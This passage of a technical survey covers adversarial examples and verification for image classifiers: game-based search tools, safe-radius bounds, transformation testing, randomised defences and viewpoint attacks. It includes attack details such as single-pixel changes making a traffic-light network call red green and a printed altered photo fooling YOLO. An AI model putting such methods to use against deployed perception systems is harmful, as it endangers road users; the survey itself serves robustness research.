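Wu and colleagues later ran the tools side by side, using only images that the classifier had labelled correctly and allowing ten minutes for each. The older game did much worse this time:

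| Method | Pixels changed on MNIST, first comparison | Pixels changed on MNIST, later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | not yet built | 6.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 7.07 |
| Game of Wicker and colleagues | 14.1 | 27.96 |
| JSMA | 17 and 20 | 33.86 |

Wu and colleagues left out images that the classifier already got wrong, because some tools count them as adversarial examples at distance zero, which lowers those tools' average distance. DeepGame's leading score is little evidence for tree search, because for this test the tool used a different algorithm (a version of A*, explained below) and chose features by measuring how sensitive the network's output was to each pixel.

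Wicker and colleagues attacked the network that won a contest run by the dashboard-camera company Nexar. It labels pictures as showing a red traffic light, a green one or neither, with an accuracy above 90%. Each picture consists of 37,632 values. Changing an average of 4.85 of them changed the label, and the search took 0.3 seconds per picture. The researchers also tried to change the labels of about 500 pictures to green, excluding those the network already labelled green, and succeeded with every one after changing an average of 3.23 values. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light green with 90% confidence.

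The network is fragile, but Wicker and colleagues point out that a real car would also rely on other sensors. An attacker would also need a way to alter single pixels in the camera's picture. However, when the researchers printed one altered photograph of a traffic light and photographed the print from several angles and distances, the object detector YOLO still misread it.

Like the pixel attacks in the previous section, the game returns a misclassified near-copy of one photograph, not a description of a blind spot such as trouble with green lights at dusk.

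### The maximum safe radius

DeepGame was meant to provide guarantees as well as find adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues define the maximum safe radius of an image as the distance to its nearest adversarial example, so no smaller change can fool the classifier. An attack gives only an upper bound on this radius. If it finds an example at distance 3, the radius is at most 3. A guarantee requires a lower bound, a distance within which the program has ruled out every adversarial example.

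They also define a quantity called feature robustness, for which the players do compete. The program divides the image into separate features. Player II still looks for the nearest adversarial example, but player I now picks the features in which that is hardest.

In one illustration, a picture consists of sky, trees, a cat and grass, and distance is the number of changed pixels. To change the label, an attacker confined to one feature has to alter three pixels in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat or five in the grass. An attacker who may combine features needs only two. The maximum safe radius is therefore 2, while in the simplest version of the game player I would choose the grass, where the distance is 5. If an attacker can change at most four pixels, confining them to the grass makes the image safe. A tester can learn from this which parts of the picture the label depends on,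 but only for that one picture.

### Why a finite grid can be enough

A pixel can take any value between 0 and 1 in this theory, so an image has infinitely many neighbours. DeepGame checks only a grid of them, in which each pixel differs from its original value by a whole number of steps of size τ. The grid can represent all the images in between only if the predicted class doesn't change and then change back between grid points.

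Wu and colleagues rule this out with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If the constant for a class is ħ, then moving the image by a distance s changes the classifier's confidence in that class by at most ħ · s. Let g be the lead of the top class over the runner-up at some grid image, ħ₁ the constant for the top class and ħ₂ the largest constant among the other classes. Moving a distance s away can lower the top class by at most ħ₁ · s and raise a rival by at most ħ₂ · s. The label can't change as long as

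(ħ₁ + ħ₂) · s ≤ g.

Every image in the region lies within half a cell of some grid image, where the size D of a cell is the distance between its opposite corners. Putting D/2 in place of s gives the condition

D ≤ 2g / (ħ₁ + ħ₂).

If this holds at every grid image, the grid's answer for the maximum safe radius is off by at most D/2.

In the L-infinity distance, D equals τ because no pixel differs by more than one step between corners. If the lead is 0.2 and the constants sum to 20 (both numbers are invented), the step can be at most 2 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.02. To cover every change of up to 0.1 in either direction, each pixel then needs 11 levels (−0.10, −0.08 and so on up to +0.10). A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so the grid contains 11^784 images, or about 10^816.

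The other distances require a smaller step. In L2, a cell's diagonal is τ√784 = 28τ, so with the same constants the step shrinks to about 0.0007. In L1, it shrinks to about 0.00003. Wicker and colleagues had earlier stated a similar condition for L1 that left out the factor for the number of pixels. Their version covers only images within τ/2 of a grid point, and the middle of a cell is further away than that when two or more pixels can vary.

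Another difficulty is that the condition has to hold at every grid image, including those close to a change of label. If two neighbouring grid images in the example had different labels, each with a lead of at least 0.2, one class's lead over the other would have to change by at least 0.4 in a single step of 0.02. A change of 0.4 is the most the constants allow, and in L1 or L2, where the step has to be smaller, it is impossible. So, apart from this borderline case, the condition can hold only where every grid image gets the same label. It can prove that a region is free of adversarial examples, but it can hardly ever give an error bound on the distance to an adversarial example inside the region.

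Nobody can check 10^816 images, but the same argument applies to any function with a known Lipschitz constant, including one whose inputs are scene parameters. There might be three of these, such as the rotation, distance and lighting of a school bus. If someone had a bound on how fast the combined output of the renderer and network can change as they vary, and it also required 11 levels of each, the grid would have 11³ = 1,331 points, which a computer could render and classify in minutes. The advantage shrinks as the scene gains objects. With ten objects and three parameters for each, the grid would have 11^30 points, or about 10^31.

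The bound is the hard part because pixel colours jump at the edges of moving objects, and a discontinuous function has no Lipschitz constant.

### Lower and upper bounds in practice

DeepGame computes upper and lower bounds that approach the maximum safe radius. It uses Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound, which decreases whenever the search finds a closer adversarial example.

For the lower bound, DeepGame uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* always extends the image with the lowest estimated total distance, which is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance still to go. Wu and colleagues use g / (ħ₁ + ħ₂) as the estimate, the classifier's lead divided by the fastest rate at which it can shrink. This never overestimates, so A* can't skip a nearer adversarial example on the grid. When it has checked every grid image up to some distance without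 finding one, that distance becomes the new lower bound. (For the comparison of attacks above, Wu and colleagues inflated the estimate, which makes the search quicker but gives up the guarantee.)

Feature robustness needs a different algorithm because the players have opposite aims. The algorithm is alpha-beta pruning, also used in chess programs, which skips branches that can't affect the result. Suppose player I already knows that one feature has no adversarial example closer than distance 4. If player II finds an adversarial example at distance 3 in a second feature, player I will never choose the second feature, so the program can stop searching it.

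The bounds move towards each other very slowly. For one MNIST digit, Wu and colleagues report an upper bound of 2.84 in L2 distance and a lower bound of 0.012, which leaves the true radius uncertain by a factor of more than 200. A single round of A* took minutes at first and hours once the tree had grown. The gap widened when they let the program change more of the picture for the same number of rounds. The bounds were closer for a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, whose feature robustness was between 0.48 and 1.75.

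The guarantee has two further limits. It doesn't cover L0, the distance both papers use in their comparisons with other attacks, and it assumes that the Lipschitz constants are already known. Several of the tools that Wu and colleagues suggest for estimating these constants need full (white-box) access to the network, so a guarantee may require such access even though the search needs only the network's outputs.

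### Trying every rotation

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoids the explosion by leaving out arbitrary pixel changes. Its tool, VeriVis, takes a photograph and one transformation and tries every distinct image the transformation can produce. It handles twelve transformations: four smoothing and similar filters, contrast, brightness, a patch that hides part of the picture, rotation, shear, scaling, shifting and reflection.

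There are infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees, but only finitely many rotated pictures. VeriVis rotates the position of each pixel and rounds the result to the nearest whole pixel, so a tiny change of angle usually makes no difference. The picture changes only at certain critical angles, where some pixel crosses the halfway line between two positions. VeriVis computes these angles and tests one picture for each. The number of pictures grows as a power of the image size, not exponentially. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels the maximum numbers are:

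| Transformation | Range | Distinct settings to test |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 |
| Shift | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 |
| Contrast | factor of 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 |

VeriVis needs only the model's outputs, which allowed Pei and colleagues to test five commercial image-recognition services as well as six ImageNet classifiers and four networks that steer a car. For a classifier, a violation is a transformed image whose top label differs from the one the model gave the original. The test therefore doesn't require correct labels, but it measures consistency rather than correctness. If the model mislabeled the original, the new label may be correct and still count as a violation.

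Pei and colleagues found violations in all fifteen systems. They also report that models passed every test on about 31.7% of images, but that figure is the average for one network, MobileNet, over four of the simpler transformations. MobileNet normally classifies 70.7% of images correctly, so the share on which it gave a consistent answer under each transformation was, on average, less than half its normal accuracy.

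VeriVis's best-known result is that it finds up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient-based methods. This figure comes from a comparison with projected gradient descent on brightness changes alone, and it is a count of brightness settings rather than photographs. On the ImageNet classifiers, VeriVis found on average between 22 and 43 bad settings per photograph out of 200. An attacker needs only one of them, so a gradient search that stops at the first failure is enough for an attack, but the comparison shows that it is a poor way to estimate how many settings fail.

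A full list also shows how the failures are distributed. With average smoothing, MobileNet tended to fail on a picture whenever the blur exceeded some threshold, and a tester could describe that range as a blind spot for the picture. Under brightness changes, Pei and colleagues could see no pattern in the settings that failed, so even a complete list can leave the tester without a general description of the failures.

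Combining transformations makes the number of pictures explode again, because the numbers of settings multiply. Rotation together with shifting gives 95,496 × 400, or about 38 million, pictures. At the 5.9 milliseconds per picture that VeriVis needed for one of the larger networks, checking them all would take two and a half days for a single photograph.

### What became of the two approaches

Verification of pixel changes has moved away from grids. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which 13 tools took part. A typical problem gives the tool a network, an image and a limit ε on the pixel changes. The tool must either prove that no change within the limit alters the label or find one that does. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

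The winner, α,β-CROWN, checks whole regions of images instead of single images. It calculates limits on what each part of the network can output for any image in the region, and passes these limits from layer to layer until it has a worst case for the final answer. If the correct class still scores highest in that worst case, the region is safe. Otherwise the tool uses branch and bound, which means it splits the problem into smaller cases with tighter limits and tries again. The tool requires white-box access, which lets it rule out infinitely many images without testing them individually.

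Tree search is now also used to decide which piece of a problem a verifier should examine next after splitting it. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to examine first the pieces that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. A wrong choice slows verification but doesn't make the proof invalid. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) argues that this search follows a fixed policy and does poorly when its guesses are wrong. It proposes a more random order that can be rerun with a different seed. ACT, which draws on tree search and several other ideas, came tenth in the 2026 contest.

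Work on transformations has stayed closer to the questions raised by scene search. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), including Huang, a co-author of both game papers, looked for the worst combination of rotation, scaling and shifting. Their tool, GeoRobust, divides the range of settings into boxes, tests the centre of each, and keeps splitting the boxes that could still contain the worst case. On ImageNet pictures it usually took a few seconds for a common network, and across 18 classifiers larger networks tended to be more robust. If the network has a Lipschitz constant, GeoRobust is guaranteed to get as close as desired to the worst case, given enough queries. It doesn't need to know the constant, but when it stops early it estimates one from the slopes between the points it has tried. Those slopes can underestimate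 the constant, so the resulting lower bound is not proven.

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) obtain proofs of robustness in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. They compute bounds on the value of every pixel as an image rotates, shifts, shears or changes size, then pass these bounds to a network verifier. This settled up to 32% more cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than earlier methods.

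In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the method from flat pictures to a moving camera. Their work comes closest to the missing bound for renderer and network together. They assume a flat scene, such as a road sign or runway, with nothing in front of it. A formula then gives each pixel's value for any camera position, and they can calculate how fast that value may change. The verifier uses this result to check the network.

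So far it certifies very little. For an MNIST classifier, it proved the label stable for 76% of images when the camera turned by up to 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10. For a network that checks whether a runway is visible, it certified 16% of images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres and 1% when it turned by up to 1 degree. An uncertified image isn't necessarily a failure, because the limits also allow some pictures that no camera position would produce, and the limits get looser as the movement gets larger.

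A school bus is a harder case than a runway because, as it turns, some sides disappear and others come into view, and no formula for flat surfaces can predict what they look like. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) is a step towards handling such scenes. It uses Gaussian splats, which represent a three-dimensional scene as many soft coloured blobs, and computes constraints that cover every image a camera could take from a continuous range of positions. It is 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier method of this kind, which handled scenes built from meshes. A verifier would still have to prove that the network gives the right answer for every image that meets the constraints.

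## Theory of the contest between an attacker and a changing classifier

A real defender can respond to an attack by retraining or replacing the classifier, which stayed fixed in the previous section's search games. Several groups have used game theory to study whether this contest reaches a stable outcome and what the best defence would be.

### Rules and terms

The defender chooses a classifier h. The attacker chooses a rule φ that turns each image x, with correct label y, into an altered image at most a distance ε away. The score is the expected error, which is the probability that the classifier mislabels an altered image:

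R(h, φ) = P( h(φ(x, y)) ≠ y ).

The defender wants this number to be small and the attacker wants it to be large. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. A defender who moves first, against an attacker who then studies the classifier, has to solve

min over h of [ max over φ of R(h, φ) ].

This is the problem behind Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, except that it counts errors directly where they used a loss.

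A pure strategy is a single choice, such as one network. A mixed strategy is a random choice among several options with fixed probabilities. For example, the defender might keep two networks and toss a coin to decide which one classifies each image. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone.

### The smallest example

Suppose the defender has two classifiers, A and B, and the attacker has two ways to alter a photograph. Perturbation a fools only A, and perturbation b fools only B.

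| | Attacker uses a | Attacker uses b |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender uses A** | error | correct |
| **Defender uses B** | correct | error |

If the defender always uses A, the attacker uses a and succeeds every time. Always using B fails in the same way against b. If the defender instead uses A with probability p and B otherwise, a succeeds with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. The attacker picks the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender does best by setting p to ½, where either attack succeeds half the time.

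An attacker who has to commit first faces the same problem, and can also guarantee a success rate of ½ by tossing a coin to choose between a and b. The two coin tosses form a mixed equilibrium. The game has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell of the table one player would do better by switching.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows the same conflict in a tiny dataset. Half of the points are blue and lie at 0 on a line, and the other half are red, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier labels everything left of −½ red, and the other labels everything right of ½ red. Each gets a quarter of the points wrong without an attack and all of them wrong under attack. Choosing between them at random with equal probability reduces the average error under attack to three quarters,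 because only one of them misclassifies a blue point moved to −1 or 1. Both still misclassify every red point that the attacker moves to 0.

All this assumes that the attacker knows both classifiers and how likely each is to be used, but can't predict the coin toss. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls such an attacker an oblivious adversary. The protection weakens quickly if the attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly and the defender tosses again each time. If each try has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%.

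### Why no single classifier is the end of the contest

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether one fixed classifier could be the best defense against every attack. They studied two-class problems in which either class can occur anywhere in the input space.

The game can have a trivial equilibrium if the attacker faces no penalty. The attacker may then push every image as far as possible towards the other class, even images that the classifier already gets wrong. In a symmetrical case, the best boundary between the classes stays where it was, and the defender can't improve on it. Pinot and colleagues therefore penalized the attacker slightly, either for the share of images altered or for the average distance moved.

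The game provably has no pure Nash equilibrium under either penalty. When the penalty depends on the share of images altered, the attacker alters only images close enough to the boundary to cross it. The strip they leave then contains no images of their own class, so the defender does better by giving that strip the other label. This moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Adversarial training can therefore never produce a fixed classifier for which the attack it trained on remains optimal. The result also means that an attack built to work on an unknown classifier is always weaker than one tailored to a known classifier.

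Pinot and colleagues then proved that randomising helps the defender. For any classifier h₁, if h₂ is the best response to the best attack on h₁, then a random mix of the two with enough weight on h₁ has a strictly lower worst-case score than h₁ alone. In their toy illustration, the attacker can flip 8 points against the original classifier, 7 after adversarial training and 6.5 on average against a mix. The theorem assumes an attacker who doesn't randomise and gives no minimum size for the improvement.

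### When both sides randomise

Meunier and colleagues dropped the price and let the attacker randomise too. Let μ be the defender's distribution over classifiers and Q any distribution of altered images that the attacker can produce by moving each image at most ε. They proved that

min over μ of [ max over Q of the expected error ] = max over Q of [ min over μ of the expected error ].

Strictly, the minimum may be a limit that the defender can approach but never reach. The difference between the two sides is the duality gap, which measures the advantage of moving second. Here it is zero, so an attacker who commits to a randomised attack without seeing the defender's mix can do as much harm as one who sees it first. The result holds for any distribution of data, provided the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition, as the plain count of errors does for ordinary two-class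 networks. There are then always strategies as close to an equilibrium as desired, and an exact equilibrium exists if the defender has a finite list of classifiers.

The theorem doesn't imply that a mix beats the best single classifier. If one classifier labels every permitted image correctly, mixing adds nothing, and Meunier and colleagues note that an optimal fixed classifier always exists when the classes are far enough apart. Classes of photographs probably are in most cases, since people can still recognise the images after a change of 8/255. Randomising would then help only because no one can train a network that classifies the altered images as well as people do. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* gives a matching condition, which is that mixing helps when several models are equally good in the worst case and no single input is bad for all of them.

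### What the algorithms achieved

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks. They trained one adversarially, attacked it, and trained the other on the attacked images. Their defence used the adversarially trained network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly under a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83% to 80%.

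Meunier and colleagues gave an algorithm for finding the best weights for mixing a fixed list of classifiers. It starts with equal weights, finds the strongest attack on the current mix, shifts weight away from the classifiers that do badly under that attack, and repeats. It converges, but only if the attacks are nearly optimal, and finding such attacks is usually intractable. For real networks, they used a looser version that alternates between training the networks and adjusting the mixing weights. On CIFAR-10, this version beat standard adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They warned that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

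In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) argued that such gains were not real. They proved that adaptive PGD, the usual test, can overstate the robustness of randomised ensembles, and they built a stronger attack called ARC. Across several architectures, datasets and norms, the ensembles were more vulnerable than single networks with standard adversarial training.

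The red and blue points show one way a gradient attack can fail. At 0, moving left raises one classifier's loss and moving right raises the other's by the same amount. The average gradient there is zero, so an attack that starts at 0 and follows it never moves, even though a step of 1 in either direction would succeed half the time. Starting at a random point would avoid this problem in this simple case.

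Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, retested the earlier methods and proposed a new one, FRAT. It trains several networks at once and gives more weight to those with lower loss. Its attacker adds random noise to each PGD step, and so samples from many bad perturbations. Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised version, which runs in continuous time, converges to a mixed equilibrium. They tested everything on CIFAR-10 with Auto-PGD, using its cross-entropy loss and its logits-ratio loss:

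| Method | Networks | Ordinary images | Cross-entropy attack | Logits-ratio attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1 | 80.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Pinot and colleagues | 2 | 80.6% | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 79.2% | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| FRAT | 4 | 81.6% | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

Pinot and colleagues' method looks best under the cross-entropy attack and worst when both attacks are used together, so most of its original 13-point lead probably came from a weak test. FRAT's advantage is 1.8 points, and each of its training steps takes more than four times as long as a single network's. Auto-PGD still follows gradients, so this result would be more convincing if it also held against ARC.

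Randomising may also be unwelcome in practice because a user might get two different answers for the same picture. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a fixed classifier built from enough noise samples drawn in advance can replace one that adds random noise to its input, with a closely related loss under attack. Strategic classification is a related game in which people alter their own data to get a better decision. For this game, *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives conditions under which the best randomised classifier beats the best fixed one, but notes that existing regulations may restrict the use of randomised classifiers.

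### Is the game really zero-sum?

The proofs above are about the number of errors, but in practice both players optimize a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) proved in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution removes every guarantee about the trained classifier's robustness.

An attacker who raises a classifier's cross-entropy loss may not cause any errors. The loss, when suitably scaled, is never smaller than the error, so a defender who lowers the loss also limits the error, but raising the loss doesn't necessarily raise the error. Suppose the attacker can choose between two altered photographs of a bus. The classifier gives the first a probability of 0.40 for "bus" and 0.30 for each of two other labels. It gives the second 0.45 for "bus" and 0.55 for "truck". The loss is 0.92 for the first photograph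 and 0.80 for the second, so the attacker chooses the first, even though the classifier labels it correctly and mislabels the second.

Robey and colleagues conclude that the two players need different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. Their attacks match and sometimes beat the best existing ones. Networks trained against them are about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, and they avoid robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument and calls the training method BETA.

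This undermines the step from Meunier and colleagues' theorem to a training procedure, but it doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which covers the plain error count. The failure of Pinot and colleagues' mix under the logits-ratio attack fits the same pattern, because they had made the attacked training images using cross-entropy.

### Playing with camera positions

The same kind of game can be played with scene parameters in place of pixels. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, let the attacker choose where the camera stands. A move v consists of six numbers, three for rotation and three for position, each within a fixed range. Their method, VIAT, solves

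min over W of the sum over objects i of [ max over pᵢ of ( E[ L(f(render(v)), yᵢ) ] + λ · H(pᵢ) ) ],

where W stands for the parameters of the network f, yᵢ is the object's label, and pᵢ is a probability distribution over camera positions for that object. H is the entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out, and λ is a small weight. The attacker thus has a reason to find many bad viewpoints and not just the single worst one. In the terms of the game, the attacker plays a mixed strategy and the defender a pure one.

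The renderer is a neural radiance field, a small network that learns an object's shape and colours from pictures taken at several angles and can then produce new views. Training runs as follows:

1. Fit a radiance field to each object.
2. Start each object's distribution as a mixture of 15 bell-shaped clusters of viewpoints. Render 100 sampled views, see which ones raise the classifier's loss, shift the clusters towards them, and repeat 50 times.
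3. In each later round of training, update the distribution for only one object per class.
4. Draw viewpoints from the distributions. Half the time, borrow the distribution of another object in the same class.
5. Mix the rendered views with ordinary photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32, and train the network on them.

Borrowing works because objects of the same class tend to have similar bad viewpoints. Ruan and colleagues show this for four different sofas.

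They made 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes, trained on nine tenths of them, and tested on the rest:

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With common viewpoints added | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| With random viewpoints added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
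| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Unlike training against pixel changes, VIAT barely reduces accuracy on photographs. Training on random viewpoints alone produces about half of VIAT's gain in viewpoint robustness for ResNet-50 and 70% of it for ViT-B/16, and the adversarial search adds the rest. Every view carries its object's label, so misclassifying a view that people couldn't recognise would also count as an error.

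The gains were smaller on real images. On videos of everyday objects, ResNet-50 improved by between 0.5 points (shoes) and 5.5 points (cameras). On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual positions, its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. Smaller gains are to be expected because these tests don't involve a search for the worst viewpoint, but the tests are a better guide to how much the training helps with difficult viewpoints that occur by chance.

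Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that their search takes 3 minutes per object on one GPU, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool, an earlier attack of the same kind. A single pass over the 900 training objects would take 45 hours instead of 7,200. They also averaged the classifier's answers over many nearby viewpoints to certify, with high probability, how far the camera can move without changing the label. VIAT raised the average certified radius for ResNet-50 from 0.105 to 0.150, on a scale where 0.1 corresponds to 3, 7 or 18 degrees depending on which angle changes. The certificate covers the averaged classifier, which needs a model of the object to render the nearby views, so it doesn't apply to a network that sees a single photograph.

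### Omniview-Tuning

Vision-language models have the same weakness. Ruan and colleagues collected 100,000 images from bad viewpoints in a benchmark called ImageNet-V+. A large version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, scored 48.5% on the benchmark and 82.0% on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

Using VIAT on such models would take a lot of computation. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, report that it takes about 400 GPU hours for ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects. Their alternative replaces the search through a renderer with a dataset they assembled of 4.6 million captioned images, which show about 100,000 objects from many angles each. CLIP turns every image into a list of numbers, and views of the same object should get similar lists. The maximising step finds the five views of each object whose lists are furthest from the object's typical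 one. The minimising step trains a small set of added parameters to bring those five lists closer to the typical one, while keeping images matched to their captions.

For three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of the model, average accuracy on four viewpoint tests rose by 8.9 to 10.2 points. Much of that gain came from ImageNet-V+, where accuracy rose by 16.6 to 22.4 points. The training images come partly from the same collection of synthetic objects as ImageNet-V+, so the tested objects may have appeared in training. The average gain on the other three tests was between 5 and 8 points.

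Some of the losses elsewhere were large, although Ruan and colleagues report small averages and describe the losses as minimal. The smallest model fell from 75.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 61.0% to 50.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The largest model lost 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on ImageNet-R.

The game itself contributed little. The smallest model averaged 52.6% on the viewpoint tests when trained on the five furthest views, 51.5% when trained on randomly chosen views, and 42.8% without tuning. Nearly all the improvement came from having many views of each object and training the model to treat them alike. Choosing the worst views mattered much more in VIAT, perhaps because its attacker could search a continuous range of camera positions instead of a fixed set of pictures.

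### What an equilibrium can reveal about blind spots

A distribution of bad viewpoints is closer to a blind spot than a pixel perturbation is. A person can describe it as a range of camera angles for a class of object, such as sofas seen from a certain side, and check the description on new sofas. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is useful in itself because it shows which available moves do the most damage to a well-prepared defender.

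However, it covers only the available moves. Suppose the attacker in the two-by-two example discovers a perturbation c that fools both classifiers. The error at equilibrium rises from ½ to 1, and nobody could have deduced from the original table that c existed. Giving the attacker more moves can never lower this error, so an equilibrium computed from a short list of attacks gives an optimistic estimate of how the defender would do against a longer one.

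The result also depends on which classifiers the defender can choose from. In the example with red and blue points, the even mix is best if the defender has only those two classifiers. A third classifier that calls every point blue gets half of them wrong however the attacker moves them, compared with three quarters for the mix. It never identifies a red point, but no defence can have a lower error rate against an attacker who can move every point to 0.

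VIAT's attacker can only move the camera around one object at a time. A network could reach equilibrium in that game and still miss a school bus in fog or behind a parked truck, unless someone had added fog and trucks to the simulator.

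## Controlled experiments with 3D renderers

Researchers have looked for failures by changing the settings of a renderer in several experiments, including the camera search in VIAT. A renderer lets a tester turn a school bus by ten degrees and keep everything else in the picture the same. Most of these experiments tested old image classifiers, so their failure rates are mainly of historical interest. But the experiments are still the best evidence on which kinds of search work over scene parameters and what the failures look like.

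### From scene parameters to an image

A renderer stores an object as a mesh, which is a list of small triangles with corners at known points in space. The scene also has textures (the pictures that cover the object's surface), a background, lights and a camera. To produce an image, the renderer:

1. moves every corner v of the mesh to R_y R_p R_r v + T, where the three R terms rotate the object and T shifts it;
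2. projects the corners onto the camera's image plane;
3. works out which triangle is nearest to the camera at each pixel;
4. colours the pixel using that triangle's texture and the light falling on it.

The three rotations are yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (tipping sideways). Together with the three shifts, they make up the object's pose, a list of six numbers w. If φ stands for everything else in the scene and f_t for the probability that the classifier gives to some wrong label t, the search problem is

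max over w of f_t( render(w, φ) ).

A tester who doesn't mind which wrong label wins can minimise the probability of the correct one instead.

Step 3 makes gradients hard to get from a renderer because it causes sudden jumps in colour at the edges of moving objects.

### Five ways to search

Random sampling draws each scene independently of earlier results. It is the only one of the five methods whose failure rate directly estimates how often the model fails across the whole range.

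The finite-difference method estimates the slope for each parameter by rendering the scene twice, with the parameter slightly higher and slightly lower:

[ L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2) ] / h.

Estimating gradients with finite differences works with any renderer, but a scene with nine parameters takes 18 renders per step. A differentiable renderer computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, but it has to smooth over or ignore the jumps in pixel values at object edges, so its gradients can be misleading.

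CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) and reinforcement learning both sample candidates from a probability distribution over the scene parameters, then shift the distribution towards the candidates that most reduced the vision model's performance.

| Search | Needed from the renderer | Needed from the model | Renders per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Images | Labels | 1 |
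| Finite differences | Images | Confidence scores | 2 per parameter |
| Differentiable renderer | Images and gradients | Gradients | 1, plus a backward pass |
| CMA-ES | Images | Confidence scores | 1 per candidate |
| Reinforcement learning | Images | Confidence scores | 1 per sample |

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used CMA-ES to move a virtual camera. Their search works like this:

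1. Start from a camera position at which the classifier is right, and centre a round, bell-shaped cloud on it.
2. Draw several candidate positions from the cloud and render the object from each.
3. If the classifier gets any of these images wrong, stop.
4. Otherwise, rank the candidates by the classifier's confidence, lowest first.
5. Move the centre of the cloud to an average of the best candidates, and stretch the cloud in the direction in which they lie.
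6. Go back to step 2, for up to 15 rounds.

Here is one round with invented numbers. The camera starts at (2.0, 1.0, 4.0), where the classifier gives "chair" a probability of 0.80.

| Candidate | Position | Probability of "chair" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2.1, 1.0, 4.0) | 0.78 |
| B | (1.9, 1.2, 4.1) | 0.61 |
| C | (2.0, 0.9, 3.8) | 0.84 |
| D | (1.8, 1.1, 4.0) | 0.66 |

B and D are the best, and the average of their positions, (1.85, 1.15, 4.05), becomes the new centre. In practice, the best candidate usually gets more weight. In both, the first coordinate fell and the second rose, so the algorithm stretches the cloud in that direction, and the next candidates will more often combine the two changes. The algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so a sudden jump in a pixel's colour does not disrupt the search.

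### Random poses of familiar objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 3D models for *Strike (with) a Pose* and kept the 30 best, all of objects in ImageNet classes. Twenty were vehicles, including a school bus, and the rest included a traffic light and an umbrella. The main classifier they tested, Inception-v3, correctly labels 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. On 36 ordinary views of each object, it was correct 83.23% of the time, so the rendering itself didn't make the objects hard to classify.

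They then drew a million random poses of each object under each of three lighting settings. The classifier was right on 3.09% of the images for the median object, which is the source of the paper's best-known claim, that classifiers get 97% of the pose space wrong. It was right on 3.48% of the images for the school bus, 0.29% for a jeep and 49.88% for the umbrella. Correct answers were concentrated at close range and around a few angles.

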